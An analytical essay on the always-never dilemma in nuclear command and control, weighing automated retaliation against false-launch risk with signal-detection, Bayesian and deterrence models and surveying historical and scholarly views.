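# The always-never dilemma in automating retaliation and escalation

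## What the always-never dilemma is, and what an automatic response changes

The always-never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A government wants its nuclear weapons to work every time it properly orders their use, even if a surprise attack has just killed half its leaders. It also wants them never to work without such an order, whether because of an accident or an officer acting on his own. Many steps that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet.

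An automatic response is a military action that a system starts without a fresh human decision when set conditions, called its trigger, are met. Automating nuclear retaliation makes a response to a real attack more likely, because it no longer depends on a leader who may be dead, cut off or unwilling. It also raises the risk of a mistaken launch, because there may be nobody left to notice that the attack is not real.

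The political scientist Peter Feaver named the always-never dilemma and gave it its usual form in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the American arsenal. In an article from the same period, quoted in *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), he wrote that decision-makers want high assurance that the weapons will work when directed, and similar assurance that nobody will use them "in the absence of authorized direction". These two demands are called the always side and the never side.

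Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), took up Feaver's phrase and concluded that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Commanders had to be able to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, and to do it as well after a catastrophic attack on the United States as in an American first strike, all without ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan judged that the commands had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he attributed their failures to limits that any organisation faces. "Always" and "never" are absolutes, but any real force has some chance of failing to fire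 and some chance of firing wrongly, so a government has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had recognized this trade-off by the late 1950s. As Narang and Sagan (2022) recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, he wanted the United States to fund a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and then hit back. He conceded that the alertness, dispersal and mobility this force required would raise the risk of an unintended war, to a smaller but still significant extent.

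Arceneaux claims that any effort to make an arsenal reliable weakens its safeguards, and that any effort to make it safer leaves it more open to a first strike. That seems too strong. A better radar can miss fewer attacks and also raise fewer false warnings, and a sturdier communications link helps a president call off a launch as much as order one. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), claim only that many measures that serve one goal put the other at risk. They add that governments cannot solve the problem simply by spending more, because communications hardened against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build them at all.

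### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers describe the full problem as a trilemma, because American political authorities also demanded that civilians control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. This demand is separate from the always and never requirements, since a country could have a perfectly reliable and perfectly safe arsenal with its generals holding all the authority.

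In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* remarks that some might call this maximum civilian control. The arrangement weakens the "always" side of the dilemma, because one person can fall ill, die in the opening attack or be out of reach. The legal line of succession runs from the vice president through two congressional leaders to the cabinet, but Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, even if they were still alive.

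Pre-delegation gives commanders authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. The United States practised it for part of the Cold War. In practice it passes control to officers, who may read their instructions broadly. Civilians remain in charge on paper, because the president writes the conditions as tightly as he likes and takes the authority back once communications return.

A machine seems likely to do better in this respect because it follows the rule as written and doesn't have a bold general's temperament. But civilian leaders would exercise their control only when they approved the rule. Feaver and Geers point out that pre-delegated instructions have to cover scenarios that planners can only dimly imagine. The same is true of a program, which, unlike an officer, can't notice when its instructions no longer fit.

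### From sensor report to launch

The always-never dilemma arises at every step between the first sign of an attack and a reply: the sensor report, the assessment of that report, the decision, the order and the launch.

Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and someone has to set how strong a signal must be before it counts as a missile. A lower threshold means fewer missed attacks, which are real attacks that the warning system reports too late or not at all, but more false alarms, which are warnings when there is no attack. Christopher Clary describes the same tradeoff in Narang and Sagan's volume for software that searches images for mobile missile launchers. More sensitive software flags more vehicles that are not launchers.

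Officers then assess the report. A command that acts on the first warning, without waiting for a different kind of sensor to confirm it, gains minutes it may badly need, but an error in one instrument can then affect every later step. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a computer error and did not pass it to his superiors. A rule that sent every warning straight to the top would have saved time, but it would have prevented him from using his judgement.

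At the decision stage, launch on warning serves the always side of the dilemma. It means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded, so that the missiles are launched before they can be destroyed in their silos and leaders can act before they are killed. The alternative, retaliation after detonation, means firing only once nuclear explosions on one's own territory are confirmed, which exposes the force and the leadership to the attack. But launch on warning depends entirely on the sensors. Clary calls it perhaps unwise for states facing the United States, partly because the limited accounts of the American and Soviet systems suggest a high rate of false alarms. He doubts that it is even possible for India and Pakistan, because missile flights between them are so short.

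Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, would go further in the other direction. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, he proposes that the United States assume a reply to a surprise nuclear attack can reasonably wait many hours, and that it keep launch under attack (a close relative of launch on warning) only as an option for extreme alert. Davis says launch under attack was the working default in the Cold War, whatever policymakers intended.

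An order then has to reach the forces. Pre-delegation serves the always side here, because a commander who already has authority can give the order even if the attack has cut every line to the president. But Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, with no coded lock that only the political leadership can open. Only his integrity then prevents him from issuing an unauthorised order that looks authorised to everyone below him.

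For the launch itself, a state can keep warheads mounted on their missiles and free of permissive action links, the coded locks that stop whoever holds a weapon from using it without the code. The crews can then fire at once, but without that physical barrier they can also fire when they should not. Arceneaux and Feaver, in a chapter of the same volume, observe that every state must give its operators usable weapons at some point if it means to fire them, so they classify states by whether this happens in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Doing it early in a crisis has a danger of its own, because an adversary may take the preparations as a sign of attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a declared red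 line.

A false launch, which is a retaliation that follows from a false alarm, fits Feaver's wording a little awkwardly. If a president orders one, the launch is authorised even though there was no attack. With an automatic response this problem mostly disappears, because the leaders authorised a reply only to an actual attack, so nobody authorised this launch. In both cases, the never side is plainly meant to rule out a false launch.

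### Which step the machine takes over

People who argue about "automating nuclear weapons" often have different links of the chain in mind, and the dilemma bites differently at each.

When a machine only warns, people still decide how to respond, and they can stop a false alarm provided they are willing to disbelieve the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz report the hope that artificial intelligence could make early warning more accurate by processing sensor data more efficiently, which would help with both sides of the dilemma. The gain would be smaller against an adversary with few missiles, because there would be less data to sort. They also give reasons for doubt. Nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

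Automating execution means having machines check and transmit an order that a person has already given, and prepare the missiles. Davis says that most effort on nuclear command has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides, and he quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said the American system "is designed for speed and decisiveness". Speed helps a retaliatory strike launch in time, but it also leaves less time to catch a forged or mistaken order. A machine confined to execution cannot turn a false alarm into an attack, because a person must first believe the alarm and order the attack.

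The dilemma is sharpest at the decision to launch. If a system launches whenever it finds that the trigger conditions hold, a mistaken finding causes a mistaken launch. Some designs are only partly automatic. Default-to-hold systems respond only if a person approves, while default-to-launch systems respond unless a person stops them. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the Soviet Perimeter system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and for a lost connection to the leadership. If it found both, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to act for a launch to happen.

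### Why a threat to retaliate can be hard to believe

Being able to fire back is only part of what deters. The adversary also has to expect that it will happen.

Suppose that deterrence has failed and the warheads have landed. Firing back will not bring back the dead, and it may provoke a further attack on whatever is left. A leader who asks only what can still be gained may find little reason to retaliate. Leaders may not reason like this, since anger, duty and the wish to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons all push towards retaliation. But an adversary can work through the same reasoning before it attacks and may conclude that no retaliation will come, in which case the threat fails to deter even though the missiles work.

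How serious this is depends on what the threat protects. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own homeland, and say that scholars disagree about credibility in other cases. When a threat protects the homeland, there is therefore less doubt for an automatic response to remove, and its main contribution would be to ensure that retaliation is still possible.

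For the harder threats, Schelling worried that the Soviets would expect Americans to think it over and find a way to give them "one more chance". His remedy was to get into a position where one cannot fail to react, or where failing to react would be overwhelmingly damaging. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts such remedies into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's later payoffs and manipulating risk. Automation is about as pure a case of the first as one could design. Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have an automatic response in 1959, though as far as anyone could tell he had no machine to carry it out. He told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues around the table repeated the word in chorus.

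Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating nuclear launch can make a threat more credible because it removes the human decision to fire. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Giving launch authority to junior officers, or keeping missiles on high alert, still leaves a person who must choose to fire. A computer would launch even if the result were ruinous, unless it was programmed to take that into account. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that automation also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they call it extremely dangerous.

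Automatic retaliation makes a threat more believable because it removes the person who might decline to fire after a real attack. That same person might also have stopped a false alarm by disbelieving a faulty radar. Schelling thought it would not be crazy to bind oneself to a catastrophic reply if one could be sure that the Soviets understood the rule and had control over themselves. Both conditions concern the adversary, but because false alarms can occur, the trigger must also fire only when the adversary has actually broken the rule.

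A government may be able to gain some of the deterrent benefit of automation without accepting all of the added risk of a mistaken launch. It could leave a person to decide whether the attack is real and automate everything after that decision. The adversary would still have some doubt about retaliation, because a reluctant officer can always say that he was unsure. Alternatively, the system could respond only after nuclear explosions on the country's own soil, which should be harder to mistake than a track on a screen, but the country would then have to absorb the first strike.

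An automatic response also still depends on some human choices. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people would have to design the system, switch it on and, if it had an override, refrain from using it, so an adversary can doubt that they would do any of these things. They still expect the threat to become more credible, as long as the adversary thinks there is some chance that the machine is on.

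## The decision theory of an automatic trigger

An automatic trigger fires or holds based on sensor readings. These readings are never fully conclusive, because a test launch, a burst of solar activity or a broken computer part can look like an attack, and a real attack can produce a weak signal. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, deals with this problem of telling signals from noise.

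### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a warning system reduces each reading to a single number. When there is no attack, the numbers follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During an attack, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is the same. The two curves overlap, so the designers pick a threshold and treat any number above it as an attack.

A threshold of 2, halfway between the curves, detects 97.7% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of quiet readings. At 3, the system detects 84.1% of attacks, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.13%. At 4, it detects only half of all attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.003% of quiet readings. Even at that rate, a sensor that takes one reading a minute, or about 526,000 a year, would raise some 17 false alarms a year if the readings were independent.

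Moving the threshold makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis on the American missile warning system, concluded that this trade-off is unavoidable, but a better sensor moves the curves apart, which can reduce one error without increasing the other. If the curves were 5 standard deviations apart instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would detect 97.7% of attacks, the same as before, with false alarms on only 0.13% of quiet readings, about a seventeenth as many.

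The best threshold depends on how rare attacks are and what each error costs. For any reading one can work out a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that reading is during an attack than at a quiet moment. With the original curves, the ratio for a reading *t* is e^(4t − 8), so it is 1 at a reading of 2, about 55 at 3 and about 3,000 at 4. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the system should fire only when

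likelihood ratio > (odds against an attack) × (cost of a false launch ÷ cost of not answering a real attack).

Suppose a false alarm and a missed attack do equal harm, an attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the system takes a reading every minute, with each attack showing up in one reading. The odds against an attack at any given reading are then about 526 million to one, which puts the best threshold at about 7. The system would catch roughly one attack in 800, which is little better than leaving it switched off. Detecting 97.7% of attacks would require a sensor whose curves were about 8.6 standard deviations apart, set at its best threshold.

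A bell curve deserves little trust that far from its centre, where a reading is more likely to come from a broken part than from ordinary noise. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) avoids the classic method because that method requires knowing both curves in advance. In the paper's model, an intelligence analyst updates the probability of an attack as each signal arrives, then decides whether to warn a leader now or wait for more evidence. Waiting is risky because a warning that leaves too little time to respond counts as a failure.

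They applied the model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. An analyst can reconsider what an odd silence means, but an automatic trigger takes account of silence only if its designers thought to include it.

### How often an alarm is real

Most false alarms never get far, since a second look disposes of them. The dangerous ones pass every check. Suppose that happens once in 10 years, that real attacks come once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects 99% of them. (The ten-year figure is an illustration, not an estimate from the historical record.)

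Over 10,000 years there would be 10 attacks, and the system would detect 9.9 of them on average. There would also be 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,009.9 alarms in total, 9.9 would be real, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If *a* is the yearly rate of attacks, *d* the share of them detected and *f* the yearly rate of false alarms that pass every check, then

P(attack | alarm) = ad ÷ (ad + f) = 0.00099 ÷ 0.10099 ≈ 1%.

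The 99% detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm. It is not the probability that an alarm is real, which would barely change even with perfect detection. Cutting false alarms to one a century would raise that probability to 9%, and it would exceed 50% only if false alarms were rarer than detected attacks.

The attack rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Carl Lundgren used Bayesian reasoning to put the chance of nuclear war over a sixty-six-year period above 50%, or a little over 1% a year if the risk was steady. At that rate, the formula gives about a 9% chance that an alarm is real. This is too high because Lundgren counted every route to nuclear war, including accidents and retaliation against imaginary attacks. Hellman (2020) thinks the yearly probability of a full-scale nuclear war can be estimated only to an order of magnitude or so, and considers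 10% a year almost surely too high. Even at 10%, an alarm would be real at most about half the time.

*Bayesian Updating*, a paper on the American warning system, raises the question of what to do when the evidence behind such probabilities is thin.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says "the figures may be fuzzy", but for a single alarm, a planner can average over the attack rates he thinks possible. If rates of one attack in 100 years and one in 10,000 years seem equally likely to him, the alarm has about a 5% chance of being real, and nearly all of that chance comes from the higher rate. So he can't dismiss the alarm just because the attack rate may be tiny.

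The attack rate also changes with events. If it rose a hundredfold during a crisis, to one in ten a year, the same alarm would be about 50% likely to be real. Staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system that Marsh described, could take this kind of context into account. One centre called the sensor sites to confirm a report, another compared it with more than 4,000 known objects in space, a third looked for solar activity, and an intelligence centre added any other relevant information. A trigger that uses only radar and satellite readings would apply the same threshold in a quiet week and in a crisis. Its owners could choose to arm it only during a crisis, but false alarms may also be more dangerous then. Schram (2025) notes in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that a state is more likely in wartime to mistake a faulty signal for an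 act requiring a nuclear response.

### Two sensors and a shared fault

The obvious protection is a second sensor. Suppose each sensor has a 1% false-alarm rate and misses 5% of attacks. Designers can set the system to fire only when both sensors report an attack, or when either one does.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both must report, independent errors | 0.01% | 9.75% |
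| Either is enough, independent errors | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both must report, 10% of false alarms share a cause | 0.108% | 9.75% |

If errors are independent, the "both" rule cuts false alarms to a hundredth but nearly doubles missed attacks. The "either" rule nearly doubles false alarms but cuts missed attacks to a twentieth.

The last row differs only in that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that sets off both sensors together. Each sensor's false-alarm rate is still 1%. The shared cause adds 0.1% to the false-alarm rate of the "both" rule, and the sensors' separate errors, which coincide 0.9% × 0.9% of the time, add about 0.008%. The total is about eleven times the rate for independent sensors. Adding sensors with the same weakness hardly helps. With a third, the rate would stay at about 0.1%, whereas a planner who assumed independence would expect one in a million.

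A fault like this, which misleads several sensors or checks at once, is a common-cause error. Peter Hayes's slides for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), summarise a 1987 assessment of the American system, according to which redundant sensors are very unlikely to all give false reports at the same time, but the system may defeat itself if they share a failure mode. Davis wants planners to prioritise redundancy and avoiding such failures over cost-effectiveness.

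NORAD's main safeguard was dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with sensors that work on different physical principles. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A heat source that triggers a false satellite warning shouldn't also produce a false radar track. But both reports had to pass through computers and communication lines. According to Marsh, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles fed all four main command posts directly. The radars that confirmed an attack by land-based missiles fed only NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other posts. An error at NORAD during a land-based attack could therefore have reached every post that relied on its analysis, however different the sensors were. Software classifiers have the same weakness, since those trained on similar data can make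 the same mistakes.

Confirmation also takes time. By Marsh's figures, a submarine missile reached its target 9 to 12 minutes after launch, and the coastal radars picked it up 2 to 5 minutes into the flight. Waiting for the radar could use up half the time available. For land-based missiles, radar confirmation came within the first 10 minutes of a 25-to-30-minute flight. The 9.75% in the table leaves out attacks that both sensors detect, but too late.

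### The chance of retaliation that deters

So far, the only reason considered for firing has been that an attack is under way. But governments build retaliatory forces mainly to deter attacks, and deterrence depends on the attacker's calculation.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody retaliates and ends up with a loss of *L* if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, he can expect (1 − q)G − qL from attacking. Against a payoff of zero for doing nothing, he holds back when

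q > G ÷ (G + L).

An attacker who stands to lose as much as he might gain is deterred when the chance of retaliation is above 50%. If he stands to lose 99 times as much, the cut-off falls to 1%. The losses from nuclear retaliation could easily be that large relative to the gains, and then even a force that would probably fail to retaliate can deter him.

This leaves out the possibility that he suffers retaliation without having attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model in which a defender sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack has happened and who carried it out. In their model, what deters is the increase in the chance of retaliation that attacking brings. If *r* is the chance that the defender strikes anyway because of a false alarm, the condition becomes

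q − r > G ÷ (G + L).

In the extreme case, a machine certain to fire whatever the adversary did would not deter at all. For a nuclear power in ordinary times, *r* should be small and the correction slight, but the correction grows if the adversary thinks a false launch is likely soon.

Their result also helps in choosing a threshold. On the earlier curves, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises the chance of detecting an attack by 34 percentage points and adds only 0.13 points of false alarms. Lowering it again to 2 adds less than 14 points of detection and more than 2 points of false alarms. The weaker the evidence a government agrees to act on, the less deterrence it gets for each false launch it risks.

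Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, but that committing to retaliate more after every signal isn't always best. After an attack that is especially hard to attribute, it may be better to commit to retaliating less. This supports fixing a rule in advance, but not a rule that retaliates after every warning. Their model was designed with cyberattacks in mind and assumes that a defender who knew who was responsible would be willing to retaliate. It therefore leaves out the reluctance that an automatic response is supposed to overcome, so an automatic nuclear system might add more deterrence than the model predicts.

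### Attackers who are unsure, irrational or misinformed

The cut-off still applies when the attacker is unsure whether an automatic trigger is in place. Suppose he is certain that human leaders would never fire back, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they have switched on a machine that would. He then expects roughly a 5% chance of retaliation. That is enough to stop him if he stands to lose 99 times what he might gain, but not if he stands to lose only four times what he might gain, because the cut-off is then 20%.

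The threat of retaliation can also deter an attacker who underestimates the odds. If a 1% chance of retaliation were enough to deter him, he would still hold back if he thought the chance was 9.5% when it was really 95%. But the threat can't deter some people, such as a leader who doesn't regard his country's destruction as a loss. It also can't prevent an accidental launch, because nobody made a choice that it could have influenced. An automatic system would still retaliate against that launch.

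A frightened attacker is harder to deal with. The formula gave him zero for doing nothing, but suppose he believes, rightly or wrongly, that his enemy is about to strike. Call his expected loss from waiting *D*. He now holds back only if

q > (G + D) ÷ (G + L).

With *L* at 99 times *G*, a *D* of 49 times *G* raises the cut-off from 1% to 50%. If he thinks waiting will harm him as much as retaliation would, no probability of retaliation, however high, is enough to stop him. A false alarm on his own side could put him in this position, as could fear of a false launch by the other side's machine.

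The case for automation is probably strongest when the attacker is frightened. If he is deterred only by a chance of retaliation above 80%, raising that chance from 60% to 99% could prevent the war, though the machine that raises it may be part of what frightens him. The same increase achieves nothing against a calm attacker with a cut-off of 1%, because 60% already deters him.

Attackers can also be wrong about whether the response still works. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber operations against nuclear weapons, or the systems that control them, undermine deterrence and make war more likely in a crisis. An attacker who believes he has secretly disabled the trigger will think the chance of retaliation is close to zero. If he is mistaken and attacks, the trigger still fires, but it has failed to deter him. According to an article in War on the Rocks,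 modernised command systems are more open to cyber interference because they depend more on computers.

Deterrence depends on the adversary believing that an automatic trigger exists, but only a real trigger adds a risk of false launches. A secret trigger therefore adds that risk without deterring anyone. A successful bluff like Khrushchev's in 1959 would deter without adding it.

### Nuclear risk in a smaller conflict

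Automation can also affect conflicts that neither side wants to turn nuclear. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) modelled a crisis in which using more military power also raises the risk of escalation. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Threading the Needle*, a later study of coercion, starts from the same trade-off between power and risk.

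As a way out, *Threading the Needle* (2025) proposes a conventional operation that can succeed while staying below the level at which escalation becomes likely.

In Schram's model, a defender chooses how strongly to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. A conventional war can turn nuclear by accident, and automated launch decisions are one factor that makes this more likely. To deter the challenger, the defender needs enough conventional strength that it would be willing to fight if challenged and the challenger would expect to lose more from fighting than it would gain.

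Extra nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides. It discourages the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight. In Schram's notation, *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *v* the value of what is at stake, *c* the running cost of fighting, *N* the loss from a nuclear exchange, *n* the rate at which a war turns nuclear, and *α* a number that sets how quickly wars end conventionally. With subscripts for the defender and challenger, the two conditions are

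p ≥ 1 − αv_D ÷ (c_D + nN_D) and p ≥ αv_C ÷ (c_C + nN_C).

As *n* rises, the first minimum rises and the second falls. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* and *N* equal 1, *c* equals 0.8, and both sides have the same stakes. If the stakes are worth 0.6, raising *n* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the defender's required chance of winning from 75% to 60%, so the risk helps it deter. If they are worth 0.3, the same increase in *n* raises the required chance from 62.5% to 70%, and the defender has to arm more heavily to offset the danger it has added.

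Schram gives West Germany in the Cold War as a plausible case of high stakes on both sides. His model doesn't cover a surprise nuclear attack, since neither side in it would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike. It also allows a nuclear accident only after fighting has begun, whereas a real automatic trigger could go wrong in peacetime. In the model, a defender who deters successfully may have to pay for extra arms because of the added risk, but never suffers the accident.

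### The ceiling on added false launches

To decide whether automation is worth having, a government has to compare the attacks it prevents with the false launches it adds. Let *A₀* be the yearly rate of attacks without automation, *A₁* the rate with it, and *F* the number of false launches it adds per year. If a false launch costs *k* times as much as an attack, automation reduces the expected harm only if

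kF < A₀ − A₁.

If a false launch and an attack are equally harmful, *k* is 1 and the system must add fewer false launches than the attacks it prevents. It can't prevent more attacks than would have happened without it, so *A₀* is the upper limit on the rate of added false launches. If attacks would happen once in 1,000 years without the system, then adding one false launch in 1,000 years leaves no net benefit, even if the system deters every attack. If it prevents only half of them, the limit is one false launch in 2,000 years.

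In the earlier example, a false alarm passed every check once in 10 years. A machine that fired each time would fire 200 times as often as the once-in-2,000-years limit allows, so a further test would have to reject at least 199 of every 200 such alarms. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before firing might achieve this, but running the same data through a second computer probably wouldn't.

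A country hit by mistake would probably fire back with whatever it had left, so a false launch could lead to much the same exchange as a deliberate attack. If so, *k* is about 1 for anyone who counts the deaths on both sides. A false launch might do less harm than a deliberate attack if the other side held its fire, or more if the deliberate attack would have been limited. The formula also leaves out any benefit from retaliation that reduces further damage after deterrence has failed. A government that expected a large benefit of that kind could add it to the right-hand side.

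Marsh discussed an older model by Bereanu in which a false alarm on one side automatically launches its missiles, which trigger the other side's warning system and then its missiles too. She objected that people evaluated the data at every step and that a separate computer system controlled the launch procedure. Her objection seems fair for the American system in 1985, but an automatic trigger would connect the warning system to the launch system without human evaluation. If both sides installed one, an error by either machine could start the war, so two systems that each produced one false launch in 1,000 years would together produce about one every 500 years.

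The ceiling on added false launches still applies if some attackers are irrational, but it is lower. If a quarter of all attacks would come from accidents or from people whom no threat can stop, a machine can prevent at most three-quarters of all attacks. Uncertainty about the attack rate could move the ceiling either way. At Lundgren's rate of about 1% a year, the ceiling would be one added false launch a century. That is again too high, because his total includes wars that begin with a mistake, which automation wouldn't prevent.

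Published models of launch policy support the basic trade-off. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American options, from launching only after impact to launching on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond, and they examined the trade-off between the two. Marsh judged accidental war not very probable under a policy of launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning. The deterrence models by Baliga and colleagues and by Schram, built for quite different problems, show that greater readiness to retaliate, or more nuclear risk, doesn't always deter better. None of this work estimates how many attacks an automatic response would prevent, which is the number most needed to set the ceiling.

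That number depends heavily on how likely retaliation already is. If an adversary expects a 90% chance of retaliation and automation raises this to 99%, it newly stops only attackers whose cut-offs lie between the two figures. A calm attacker in that range would have to value success at 9 to 99 times the harm retaliation would do him. But if the existing force is so vulnerable that he sees only a 0.5% chance of retaliation, raising it to 10% would stop every attacker with a cut-off of 1%.

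## Whether survivable nuclear forces make automatic retaliation unnecessary

Without automation, the likelihood of retaliation depends first on which weapons would survive a surprise attack. If a state has submarines that an attacker can't find, or missile trucks scattered over a mountain range, the attacker can't expect to destroy all of them. The state's leaders then don't have to fire in the few minutes between a warning and the first explosion. They can wait to see whether any warheads land, work out who sent them, and retaliate with the surviving weapons.

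The case against automation is that a state with survivable nuclear forces loses little by waiting, because its weapons will still be there in an hour or a day. Waiting also exposes nearly every false alarm, because no detonations follow. An automatic trigger would make an already likely retaliation only slightly more likely, and it could cause a false launch that leaders who waited would never have ordered.

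The surviving force doesn't have to be large, because by the cut-off G ÷ (G + L), an attacker with far more to lose than to gain holds back even if retaliation is unlikely. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) reason similarly that China doesn't need missiles on alert in peacetime to make its threat of retaliation credible, because its launchers sit in tunnels across vast mountainous areas and no adversary could stop it from retaliating with at least some missiles. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have also usually preferred to wait until after an attack to retaliate, because this gives them more time to analyse what has happened.

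### A surviving weapon still needs an order

Survivable nuclear forces make automatic retaliation unnecessary only if somebody with the authority to order retaliation also survives and can get the order to the weapons. People who argue that survivable forces are enough often overlook this premise.

Hiding a submarine at sea protects its missiles but not the people and radio links needed to order their launch. Ordinary radio signals fade within a short distance in seawater, so a submerged crew relies on very low frequency transmissions from large stations on shore or from aircraft trailing a long wire antenna. If an attack destroyed the transmitters and killed everyone entitled to give the order, the submarine and its missiles would be intact, but the crew would have no order to fire them unless the government had left instructions on board or given the captain authority in advance.

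American doctrine recognises that nuclear command must keep working after an attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists its core requirements for nuclear command, which include that it be "survivable" and "enduring". Endurance matters a great deal to a state that plans to wait before retaliating, because its command has to keep working for hours or days after the first explosions, despite fires, fallout and further strikes. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications.

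The chance of retaliation is therefore a product of three chances:

chance of retaliation = S × C × W

Here *S* is the chance that enough weapons survive, *C* the chance that someone with authority is then alive and able to reach them, and *W* the chance that this person gives the order. If *S* is 99%, *C* is 30% and *W* is 90%, retaliation is about 27% likely. Raising *S* to 100% would hardly change that, but raising *C* to 80% would make retaliation 71% likely. A machine that took over both the command and the decision, and worked 95% of the time, would raise the likelihood to 94%.

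Even a 27% chance of retaliation is more than enough to deter an attacker whose cut-off is 1%. It doesn't deter an attacker whose cut-off is 50%, but better communications would deter him just as well as the machine would. The machine adds deterrence only against attackers with cut-offs between 71% and 94%, who would have to value success at roughly 2.5 to 16 times the harm that retaliation would do them.

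Neither submarines nor radios make a reluctant leader more willing to retaliate. That weakness matters mostly for threats made on an ally's behalf.

### Short flights, dead leaders and small arsenals

The first opposing argument is that leaders who want to launch on warning have only minutes to decide. If most of a state's missiles are in silos whose locations the enemy knows, those minutes may be its only chance to launch them before they are destroyed.

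The kind of automatic trigger a state would need depends on whether an attack would destroy its weapons or only kill its leaders. If the missiles would be destroyed in their silos, the trigger would have to fire on warning, because little would be left to launch after nuclear explosions were detected. Triggers that fire on warning are also the most exposed to false alarms. If the weapons would survive but the leaders wouldn't, the trigger could wait for confirmed explosions. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a state with well-hidden weapons and a fragile command. This case is missing from the second-strike argument, which considers only whether the weapons would survive.

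Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new Russian weapons had strained American command so much that the United States should consider an automated system. O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that these weapons changed little. The Avangard, a missile-launched glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so it gives a president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can destroy a port but can't reach an inland headquarters in Nebraska.

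The state of these programmes in 2026 mostly supports O'Brien. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists only 12 Avangards. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that they did not believe the Poseidon was operational as of March. They also describe nearly a dozen failed tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

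His answer is weaker on cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast. He accepts that they are hard to detect and could hit Washington. He points out that this has been true for decades, but that does not remove the vulnerability. By his own account, the government's ability to disperse its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites is what protects the chain of command.

A first strike is more likely to leave a small arsenal with too few weapons to retaliate. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, an average of 20 weapons survive from an arsenal of 200. From an arsenal of 20, an average of only two survive, and there is a 12% chance that none does. Missile defences might then stop the one or two that the victim fires. Even with about 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile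 defence puts the credibility of their retaliation at risk, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

### How long each state could wait

The table compares six nuclear states. Governments rarely announce how long they could wait before retaliating, so the waiting times are rough judgements based on what each state's weapons and command arrangements would allow.

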